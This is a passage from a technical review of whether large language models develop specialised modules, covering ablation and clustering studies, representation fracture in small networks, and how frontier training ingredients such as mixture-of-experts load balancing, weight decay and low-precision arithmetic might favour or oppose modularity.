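Han and colleagues explain the modules as a way to avoid interference. To predict a word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to parse a sentence, rule out suspects, guess at motives and work out the path of a bullet. If the same neurons did all of this, the signals could get mixed up, and training could cause catastrophic interference. Saving energy, a common explanation for specialisation in the brain, can't be the reason, because the models' training loss doesn't penalise active neurons. The experiments did not vary the amount of interference, so they don't test the interference explanation directly.

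### Searching for modules without choosing the domains

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let a program find the domains itself. They ran three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on a varied set of instructions and recorded how active each neuron was on each one. The program then divided the neurons and the instructions into matching groups. It looked for the division with the highest value of

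average activity of neurons on their own group's instructions × a score for balanced group sizes

Without the second factor, the program could put almost everything into one large group. The program moves each neuron to the group that raises this value most, does the same for each instruction, and repeats both steps until no neuron or instruction changes group.

The resulting groups matched recognisable subjects, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues asked for 20 groups instead of 10, the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing.

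However, the program has to place every neuron in exactly one group, so it would return separate groups even for a model without modules. A more informative test is whether the groups' activity reveals what kind of instruction the model is processing. With 15 groups in the largest model, a simple classifier identified the category of new instructions with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for groups from K-means, a standard clustering method. The groups therefore carry information about subject matter, but Yu and colleagues measured the groups' activity rather than ablating them, so their results don't show that a group is necessary for its subject.

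### One picture, two ways of drawing it

A network can perform well without being well organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network has several separate mechanisms for one concept, such as a different way of adding in each context. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

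Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. The inputs are a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and the outputs determine its colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. A researcher can draw the activity of each hidden neuron in the same way, and so see every step of the computation.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues compared them with networks that learned to draw the same pictures by gradient descent. In their main example, a picture of a skull, the trained network was fractured and entangled, while the evolved one had something close to a single mechanism for each feature. Varying the evolved network's weights also changed meaningful features of the picture much more often than varying the trained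 network's weights did.

The Picbreeder networks started small and drew many other pictures before the skull. Their history therefore resembles evolution under changing goals, and the difference between them and the networks trained by gradient descent need not come from gradient descent itself. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed target to cause similar problems, and they don't claim that gradient descent always causes them.

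They extend the idea to language models only by analogy, in which the complete picture stands for everything a model can answer. The analogy leaves out that each small network learned one picture, whereas a language model learns a huge variety of tasks, which may interfere with one another or share useful parts.

The results of Han and colleagues are also compatible with fracture. If a model had one mechanism for arithmetic in physics problems and another for arithmetic in accounts, ablation could show two cleanly separated sets of neurons. The system would still be badly organised, because improving one mechanism would not improve the other. The overlap between arithmetic in digits and in words counts against one such fracture, but it doesn't rule out others.

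### Separable skills in shared neurons

Networks can also mix skills that would be easy to keep apart. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on inputs with 6 control bits and 18 task bits. Each control bit has three task bits of its own. The network must look at the task bits of every control bit that is on and report whether they contain an odd number of 1s in total.

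The networks learned the six simple tasks and two combined ones. One combined task used the first three control bits and the other used the last three, so they shared no task bits. A network could have solved them with separate neurons.

To test for this, Michaud and colleagues removed the neurons that mattered least for the first combined task. They removed as many as they could while a little further training could still restore that task. Often they could partly restore the other combined task too. The further training was too short to learn such a task from scratch, so the remaining neurons must have kept part of the mechanism for both.

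The result depended strongly on the random starting weights. In some networks the skills were separate enough that keeping one reliably removed the other. The researchers could also make removal more reliable by training on the first combined task with the penalty

λ Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron)

where the outer sum runs over all neurons. This penalty tends to remove whole neurons rather than scattered weights. It shows that a skill can be concentrated in fewer neurons, but since this stage of training used only one of the combined tasks, it doesn't show that the penalty would sort two useful skills into separate modules.

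Sharing can also help learning. In another experiment, networks were trained on a combined task with 16 task bits. Of the 40 networks that also practised its four parts, 27 learned the combined task, compared with none of the 40 that practised only the combined task. Skills that build on one another will therefore tend to share neurons, even in a well-organised network.

### Beyond the top 0.1 percent

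Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons. The separation they report is clearest among the few neurons with the highest scores. The overlaps in the table are averages over six models. The accuracy losses come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and give each domain equal weight.

| Share of neurons per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
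|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Tasks from different domains share almost as many of their top 5 percent of neurons as tasks from the same domain do. Ablating that many neurons removes about half of the model's accuracy within a domain, but it also lowers accuracy considerably in other domains. The models therefore seem to have small specialised cores within a larger set of neurons that many tasks share. Even the cores vary within a domain, where two tasks share fewer than a quarter of their top 0.1 percent of neurons.

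The size of the losses also depends on how the ablation works. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced activity with zeros or averages, but the losses were much smaller. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the formal-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points with values from the alternative prompt, 8.0 points with averages and 6.2 points with zeros. For physical reasoning, the corresponding losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. Values from the alternative prompt are evidence for the wrong answer, so they can mislead the rest of the model, whereas averages only remove information. The model could mostly do without these neurons, so the rest of the network can do much of the same work.

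Separate sets of neurons can still be connected to each other. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to the same list of numbers for each token, so a neuron can influence almost anything in later layers. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Han and colleagues did not measure the connections between these neurons, and they left out the attention heads. Their results are evidence of functional modularity and are consistent with Golechha and colleagues' finding that the weights of pretrained models are hard to divide into clusters.

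### Overlap before training begins

Some overlap between tasks may not come from learning. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a 410-million-parameter model from scratch and applied attribution patching after every training step. For each of 14 tasks, they kept the top 1 percent of neurons, or 983.

The two grammatical tasks that overlapped most both test whether a noun agrees with "that" or "those", one with regular nouns such as "boy" and the other with irregular nouns such as "axis". Before the first training step, when all the weights were random, these tasks already shared 15.3 percent of their top neurons. Chance would give 1 percent, but Li and Li use a stricter baseline of 4.2 percent, taken from related pairs of tasks. A third version, with an adjective before the noun, shared only about 3 percent with either of the others.

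The form of the prompts may explain part of this. The method measures activity at the last word before the answer, which in the regular and irregular tasks is the word that changes between the two prompts. Even a random network will respond to the change from "that" to "those" with much the same neurons in both tasks. In the third version, the last word is the adjective, which stays the same. None of the top neurons for that version were in the first layer, compared with about 40 percent for the other two. But Li and Li found that the first-layer neurons remained when they inserted a random word in the same place, and they leave the cause open.

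Most of the overlap still appeared during training. In one run, it stayed near its initial level for 17 steps, then jumped at steps 19 and 80, reaching more than 50 percent. The other run had similar jumps at slightly different times. At this stage the model was learning language but not physical reasoning, and the physical tasks mostly overlapped no more with one another than with tasks from other domains.

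Li and Li's evidence doesn't rule out interference as the origin of the modules. They argue that it can't be the origin because the pattern existed before learning, but the initial overlap was between two nearly identical tasks, and it more than tripled once training began. Direct signs of interference differed between runs. In one, the training signals from different tasks conflicted while the shared group of neurons was growing, but in the other the conflict was never clearly greater than in random groups.

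The study covers only one grammatical construction in detail, two runs and the first 165 steps of training, so it is weak evidence about how reasoning modules form in large models. But it does reveal a gap in the larger study by Han and colleagues, who controlled for similar prompts but not for similar answers. Tasks in the same domain often have similar answers, such as numbers in arithmetic. In artificial versions of the grammatical tasks, changing the answer words replaced about 85 percent of a task's top neurons. Running the larger study's full set of tasks on an untrained copy of one of the large models would show how much overlap comes from the tasks and the architecture alone.

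### Modules that don't line up with neurons

Saha and colleagues based the three tests mentioned earlier on three levels of modularity, which differ in how much a researcher has to transform a layer's activity to separate two tasks:

- At the unit level, each task has its own set of neurons, so it is enough to sort the neurons into groups.
- At the orthogonal level, the tasks use directions at right angles to each other, so a rotation separates them. The earlier example with the sum and difference of two units is of this kind.
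- At the linear level, the directions need not be at right angles, and the researcher may also stretch and skew the space within limits.

Suppose task A depends on x and task B on x + y. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put them on separate axes. But with the new coordinates p = x and q = x + y, a researcher can set p to zero and leave q unchanged, which makes task A fail without affecting task B. In the original units, this sets x to zero and y to the old value of x + y.

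Saha and colleagues measure a double dissociation with the score

smaller intended loss − larger collateral loss

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose ablating part A costs task A 36 points of accuracy and task B 4 points, while ablating part B costs task B 31 points and task A 3 points. The score is then 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27. Both parts have to be selective for the score to be high.

The recurrent networks mentioned earlier had 256 units, and their two unrelated tasks were to point away from a stimulus and to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used softplus units, whose output is never negative and has no upper limit, while others used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues had found clear groups of specialised units with softplus but not with tanh. In a separate experiment, tanh networks had to report either the motion or the colour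 of moving dots.

| Network and tasks | Unit level | Orthogonal level | Linear level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

For the unrelated tasks, a better search for groups of neurons raised the tanh networks' unit-level score only to 0.08.

Several checks count against the possibility that a flexible enough transformation could separate anything. For pairs of tasks that share their main computation, the linear score in tanh networks never exceeded 0.002, even with the most favourable settings. In the experiment with motion and colour, random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored below 0.001, and transformations trained on shuffled labels scored 0.01.

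### Separate information is not separate computation

All of these scores come from small recurrent networks. The study's abstract also describes ablation in vision and language models, but the experiments on those models tested retrieval. Saha and colleagues trained a transformation to put a sentence's grammar in one subspace and its meaning in another, then checked which new sentences were closest together in each. The language models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two others with 160 million and 410 million.

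In GPT-2 XL, groups of individual neurons did not separate grammar from meaning at all. A linear transformation separated them clearly into two subspaces. Searching with the meaning subspace found the sentence with matching grammar only about 5 percent as often as searching with the grammar subspace did. Searching with the grammar subspace found the sentence with matching meaning about 21 percent as often as searching with the meaning subspace did. In vision models, the same method separated what an image shows from its artistic style, although it worked poorly in one common family of networks.

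Retrieval shows that the information is available in separate directions, but not that the model uses those directions separately, or at all. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found one direction in the activity that predicted motion well and another that predicted colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Only larger subspaces, chosen because they were sufficient for a task, produced a double dissociation. The language results could therefore reflect directions that make grammar and meaning easy to read out but that the model doesn't need to keep separate.

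### A test on a single model

The evidence for and against modules comes from different networks and mostly concerns different things. Han and colleagues used ablation to show that large models contain small groups of neurons with selective effects. Kumar and colleagues, and Michaud and colleagues, showed that small networks can perform well while their mechanisms are split up or mixed together. Saha and colleagues showed that neurons can be mixed while tasks remain separable, but their ablation evidence comes only from small recurrent networks.

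A decisive test would apply all three kinds of analysis to one large language model. The experimenter would take examples from two domains and use half of them to find the neurons, orthogonal subspaces and linear subspaces that matter most for each domain. She would replace their activity with average values on the other half, enlarging the replaced part until the model lost the intended skill. The tasks would need varied answers as well as varied prompts, and an untrained copy of the model would provide the baseline.

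A high double-dissociation score for sets of neurons would show that the model has modules in the strict sense. If only subspaces scored high, the model would have functional modules spread over shared neurons. Low scores at every level would suggest that the skills are tangled. After each ablation, the experimenter should also retrain the model briefly on the missing skill. If the skill came back much faster than it could be learned from scratch, part of its mechanism would have survived outside the supposed module.

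Testing for fracture requires a skill that several domains use, such as addition. An experimenter could find the mechanism a model uses for plain sums, ablate it, and then test the model on addition in word problems, physics questions and computer programs. If the model failed at all of them, every domain would share one mechanism for addition. If it failed only at plain sums, it would have several mechanisms for addition, even if the domains separated cleanly.

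## Does standard frontier training supply any of these pressures?

Large language models seem to have small specialised cores even though, as Han and colleagues point out, their training loss doesn't penalise active neurons. Some other standard part of training might favour separation as a side effect. The most detailed public accounts of large-scale training come from companies that release their models' weights, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their strongest models.

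*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes two mixture-of-experts models. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Kimi K3, introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). Neither company designed its training to test for modules, so most links between an ingredient of that training and modularity are inferences from smaller experiments.

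### Many tasks in every batch

For most of its training, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model learned from 75.5 million tokens at a time. Training averages the errors on all these tokens before it changes the weights, so each update reflects code, mathematics, web pages and scientific papers together. This resembles very fast switching between goals, which was enough to select the modular solution in the two-by-two model.

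Mixed batches therefore supply part of what the theory of changing goals requires, because one set of weights has to work for many combinations of the same sub-problems, such as parsing a sentence or adding two numbers. But training doesn't reward a model for being quick to rewire. The text usually indicates the task, so the model can change its behaviour without changing its weights, just as an organism that can sense the season can adjust to it without evolving.

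It is also uncertain whether the solution the tasks share is modular, because nobody knows how cleanly a language model's tasks divide. Standard training closely resembles fast switching, but the conclusion that it produces modules is an inference.

### Stages that do not return

Training also changes goals slowly. DeepSeek first trained its models to predict ordinary text, and lengthened the training sequences in steps from about 4,000 tokens to a million. It then made separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, following instructions and other skills, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Finally, it trained a single student model to match more than ten specialists, with the loss

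Σᵢ wᵢ D(student, specialist i)

where D measures how far the student's predictions differ from those of specialist i, and wᵢ is the importance of that specialist. The student learns from text that it generates itself.

Each specialist is a separate model, but in the last stage one set of weights has to reproduce them all, and a single batch can contain examples from several specialists. DeepSeek used this stage to replace mixed reinforcement learning, which trains one model on all the skills together. It says the new method largely avoids the loss of performance that mixed reinforcement learning often causes. If interference between skills causes that loss, then interference does occur in large models, but DeepSeek reduced it by changing the training method instead of leaving the model to separate the skills.

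*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a different sequence, in which the developers trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens of text before later stages that included joint reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. The stages never repeat in either sequence, unlike in the training in which Sandbrink's networks specialised. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to set an old skill aside for later use.

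### Weight decay without L1 or dropout

Weight decay is the closest standard ingredient to a cost on connections. DeepSeek trained most of its weight matrices with Muon, a method for turning gradients into weight changes. Each step replaces a matrix W by

(1 − ηλ)W − ηO

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and O is the update calculated from the gradients. In the smaller model, η was 0.00027 for most of training and λ was 0.1, so decay shrank every weight by 0.0027 percent per step. A weight that received no updates would lose half its size in about 26,000 steps, and the run lasted more than 420,000. Weight decay can therefore clear away weights that the model doesn't use.

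Among the weights a network uses, weight decay does not favour fewer or shorter connections. In the two-by-two model, an ordinary L2 penalty even favoured the tangled solution over the modular one. Muon may remove that disadvantage. It rescales each update so that no direction in a matrix can grow by more than a fixed amount per step, while decay shrinks every direction in proportion to its size. Together, they limit how much a matrix can stretch any input. Neither solution in the two-by-two model stretches any input, so this limit favours neither. This is an inference from the update rule, and even if it holds, weight decay is neutral at best.

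At least at DeepSeek, frontier training no longer seems to use the penalties that produced clearer groups in small networks. The training settings in *DeepSeek-V4* include weight decay but not dropout or an L1 penalty.

### Rounding errors and limits on activity

Large models may get some of dropout's effect from rounding errors, which arise because developers store numbers with few digits to save time and memory. DeepSeek-V4 sends activity to its experts in an eight-bit format, and Kimi K3 uses eight-bit activity from supervised fine-tuning onward. In a common version of this format, the available values are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2, but 1 apart between 8 and 16. Rounding errors therefore grow with activity, and a typical error is 2 to 4 percent of the value.

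In experiments by Qian and colleagues, noise that grew in proportion to activity produced separate pathways. Rounding error has a similar form, and the argument that it might also favor modules rests only on this similarity. No result yet connects the two. The noise in the experiments was about 10 percent of the activity, and its effect on the loss grows with the square of the noise, so the smaller errors from rounding should exert about a tenth of the pressure or less. Rounding also produces the same error whenever the activity is the same, so training can partly compensate for it.

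Developers also limit extreme activity to keep training stable. DeepSeek restricts one factor in each expert unit to values between −10 and 10, and caps the other at 10. Kimi K3 uses a smoother limit, for which *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model efficiently, gives the formula

[4 tanh(g/4) σ(g)] × [25 tanh(u/25)]

where g and u are the unit's two inputs and σ rises from 0 to 1. The first factor can't exceed 4 and the second can't exceed 25. Ordinary values hardly change, since a u of 2 becomes 1.996. Such limits therefore do little of what an activity penalty does, which is to make every unit of activity costly.

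### Experts and the rule that spreads tokens over them

A mixture of experts has separate parts by design. In each layer of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, the router picks six of 384 experts for each token, and all tokens also use one shared expert. Kimi K3's router picks 16 of 896. When the router picks different experts for two tokens, training on one token can't overwrite the weights of the experts picked for the other. This protection against interference is similar to that of the gates in Sandbrink's networks, but it keeps skills apart only if the router sends them to different experts.

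Left to itself, a router tends to favour a few experts. They receive more training, which makes the router choose them even more often, and the machines that hold them become overloaded. Developers therefore add a load-balancing rule. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give the usual one as a penalty,

N Σᵢ fᵢpᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. The penalty is 1 when the load is perfectly even and N when one expert takes everything.

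The penalty's effect on specialisation depends on which tokens it covers. Suppose there are four experts and each token uses one. A document of computer code uses only experts 1 and 2, in equal amounts, and a legal document uses only experts 3 and 4, also in equal amounts. For the code alone, f and p are both (½, ½, 0, 0), so the penalty is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2, and it is the same for the legal document. For both documents together, every f and p is ¼, so the penalty is 1, the value for a perfectly even load. This division of labour therefore raises the penalty only if the rule applies to each document separately.

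Most open training software applied the rule to a micro-batch, the few sequences that one group of processors handles at a time. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, instead added up the counts across many groups. This takes little extra communication because the processors exchange only one number per expert. The table compares the two methods. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column gives the score on a test of school and university subjects.

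| Total parameters | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 |
| 43 billion | 128 | 5.779 | 57.3 |

The wider rule also changed which experts the models used. With micro-batch balancing, the models chose experts about equally often for every subject, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With wider balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The most frequently chosen experts were the same for several kinds of Chinese text but almost entirely different for code.

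The improvement from using the whole batch came from its variety of text, not from the steadier estimate of the load that a larger sample of tokens gives. Qiu and colleagues tested this by drawing a random sample from the whole batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch. Weakening the micro-batch penalty recovered little of the improvement.

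The choice of balancing rule matters most early in training. After 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with micro-batch balancing and 7.199 with wide balancing. Switching from micro-batch to wide balancing after 10,000 steps lowered perplexity only to 7.283, slightly more than half of the improvement, apparently because the router's choices had already begun to settle.

### From permitted specialists to usable modules

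Selection frequencies show which experts process a subject's tokens, but not whether the model needs those experts to handle the subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test specialisation more rigorously. Wang and colleagues did so by deleting experts, and their ordinary model performed badly without most of them. That model apparently used wide balancing too, since they list micro-batch balancing among the outdated features of an earlier model. Wide balancing removes an obstacle to specialisation by subject, but it did not by itself produce groups of experts that could work alone. Wang and colleagues obtained such groups by also requiring a document's tokens to share a pool of experts.

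Kimi-VL, a model that processes images and text, shows some evidence of weaker specialisation. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes training it further on mathematics, medicine and satellite images in turn. Training only the experts that seemed relevant to each subject gave an average accuracy of 48.0 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for training the same number of random experts and 47.4 percent for training the whole model. Some experts were therefore better suited to learning a subject than others, but the comparison doesn't show that the model could handle other subjects without those experts.

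Recent frontier models balance the load across their experts in ways that allow more specialization. DeepSeek gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when ranking experts. The bias falls when the expert is overloaded and rises when it is underused. For example, if an overloaded expert scores 0.62 for a token and another scores 0.60, lowering the first expert's bias by 0.001 per step, as in DeepSeek-V4, puts the second ahead after just over 20 steps. The bias affects only the choice of experts, so unlike the penalty, it doesn't directly change the model's weights. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 519-billion-parameter model that uses the same method.

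*DeepSeek-V3*, the report on the previous model, describes applying this rule to the whole batch. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that the load becomes more even as more tokens are counted together, so a small group of tokens can still use the experts unevenly. If the load had to be even within a sequence of 4,096 tokens, each of the 384 experts in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would receive 64 of them. If it only had to be even over a full batch of 94.4 million tokens, each expert would receive about 1.5 million, and a single document could leave most of the experts unused.

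DeepSeek still penalizes uneven use of experts within a sequence, but with a weight of only 0.0001, compared with 0.008 in the main experiments by Qiu and colleagues. DeepSeek also packs documents from different sources into the same sequence, so the penalty doesn't necessarily spread a single document over all the experts.

In the first three layers, though, DeepSeek-V4's experts can't specialise by subject. A fixed formula assigns each token to experts based only on which token it is, so the word "cell" goes to the same experts in a biology textbook and a prison memoir.

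Kimi K3 balances load across experts using the distribution of the router's scores, a method called quantile balancing. Its effect on specialists should depend on how many documents contribute to that distribution, which Kimi did not specify in its announcement. Load balancing opposes modules most strongly when it covers few documents. The trend towards balancing over more documents weakens that opposition but does not promote modules.

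### When experts sit on different machines

A large mixture of experts doesn't fit on one machine, so developers spread its experts over many. A token may have to travel to several machines in every layer. To limit this traffic, DeepSeek's earlier models restricted how many machines a token's experts could occupy. The router first picked the machines whose experts had the highest scores for the token, then chose only among the experts on those machines. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V2 also balanced the load across individual experts and across devices, and balanced the communication between devices.

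This limit resembles a locality penalty. Suppose each machine holds two experts, and each token must use two experts on the same machine. If the best two for a token are on different machines, the model has to use a worse pair. Training can then reduce the loss by developing skills that are often needed together in experts that share a machine.

The resemblance is incomplete. Experts in the same layer don't send signals to one another, so the limit restricts which experts a token can combine rather than the connections between experts. Balancing the load across machines also discourages sending a whole subject to one machine. And as with units on a grid, the limit might only determine where groups of experts end up, without making their work more separate. DeepSeek introduced the limit to control communication, and any effect on specialisation is inferred from how the limit works.

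DeepSeek-V4 no longer has this limit, because its developers found a way to transfer data while the processor computes. In the larger model, processing one token in one expert takes about 132 million arithmetic operations and the transfer of 21,504 bytes, or 6,144 operations per byte. If a processor performs no more than 6,144 operations in the time it takes to transfer one byte, the next token's data can arrive before the current calculation ends. Communication then adds almost no time, although it still uses energy.

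Natural selection acts on an animal's wiring costs, but the time and energy that a data centre spends on communication are not part of a model's training loss, so they can influence the model only if developers turn them into a routing limit or a penalty.

### Are modular solutions easier to land on?

Even with no deliberate pressure, training might favour modular networks if more settings of the weights produce them. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues for this possibility. Many changes to the weights leave a network's answers the same. A solution that allows more of these changes lies in a broader region of weight settings with low loss, and a search that moves partly at random is more likely to find a broad region and stay there.

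Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, measures this breadth. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ, the learning coefficient, is a different quantity from the strength of weight decay. In the simplest case, k weights matter, the loss rises with the square of each, and the others are free. Then λ is k/2. If ε is one millionth, a solution with one fewer weight that matters occupies about 1,000 times as much volume.

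Bushnaq and colleagues argue that separate modules preserve free directions, along which parameters can change without raising the loss. With the loss w₁²w₂², for example, w₁ can take any value if w₂ is 0, and vice versa, but the loss rises if both move away from 0. The two free directions interfere with each other, so together they count as only one. If they lie in modules that don't interact, a change in one module can't make a change in the other raise the loss, so both directions count.

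Each signal that one module sends to another adds a constraint, because changes inside the first module must leave that signal intact. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate how many free directions a connection of strength w removes, relative to a connection of strength 1, as

1 − 2 log w / log ε

With ε at one millionth, this quantity is 1 for a connection of strength 1, ⅔ for 0.1, ⅓ for 0.01 and 0 for 0.001. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore remove more freedom together than one of strength 1. An L2 penalty ranks them the other way round, because it is 0.02 for the two weaker connections and 1 for the stronger one. If the argument is right, the shape of the landscape acts more like a penalty on the number of connections than weight decay does.

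The argument is heuristic, and Bushnaq and colleagues state that it holds only if everything else is equal. Their calculation keeps the weights between the modules fixed, and letting those weights vary might reveal extra free directions in tangled networks. Tangled solutions might also far outnumber modular ones. Finally, the standard theory describes an idealised learner with unlimited data, whereas developers stop training a language model long before it reaches the lowest possible loss.

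Simple cases don't always show the effect. In the two-by-two model with a single goal and no penalty, the error rises equally steeply around every point on the line of solutions, so the modular solution is no broader than the tangled one.

Broad regions may also favour sharing. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate that a group of n units that always switch on and off together can contribute about n² free directions. Four units contribute about 16 as one group but only about 8 as two separate pairs. Networks that perform fewer distinct operations therefore tend to lie in broader regions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that two tasks might come to share one mechanism instead of each developing its own.

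Few studies have tested the argument. The team that failed to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's retina result reported informally that modular solutions to that task seemed to lie in broader regions, and called for replications. No one seems to have run a comparable test in a language model.

### Comparisons that would settle the open cases

Small language models would be enough for a first test of each ingredient. An experimenter would train several models per condition to the same loss, then measure double dissociations on new text, for both subspaces and sets of units. The last column of the table gives the conditions to compare.

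| Ingredient | Pressure it resembles | Likely strength | Evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batches | Very fast switching between goals | Unknown | Inference from the two-by-two model | The same documents in mixed batches or in alternating blocks of one subject |
| Successive stages | Interference, without a return to old goals | Weak | Inference from small networks and fine-tuning | One pass through the stages or repeated short cycles |
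| Weight decay | Cost on the size of weights | Neutral at best | Small experiments; inference for Muon | No decay, decay or an L1 penalty |
| Eight-bit activity | Noise that grows with activity | Probably weak | Inference from the form of the error | Eight-bit activity, sixteen-bit activity, or sixteen-bit with added proportional noise |
| Sparse experts | Protection from interference | Depends on the router | Partial specialisation in Kimi-VL; deletion of experts by Wang and colleagues | A learned router or a fixed random assignment of tokens |
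| Load balancing | Pressure against specialisation by subject | Strong over few documents, weak over many | Selection frequencies measured by Qiu and colleagues | Narrow or wide balancing, followed by ablation of each subject's experts |
| Limit on machines per token | Locality penalty | None in DeepSeek-V4, unknown elsewhere | Inference from the routing mechanism | No limit, fixed groups of experts, or groups redrawn at every step |
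| Breadth of solutions | Cost on the number of links between modules | Unknown | Heuristic argument; informal retina results | The breadth of modular and tangled solutions with equal loss |
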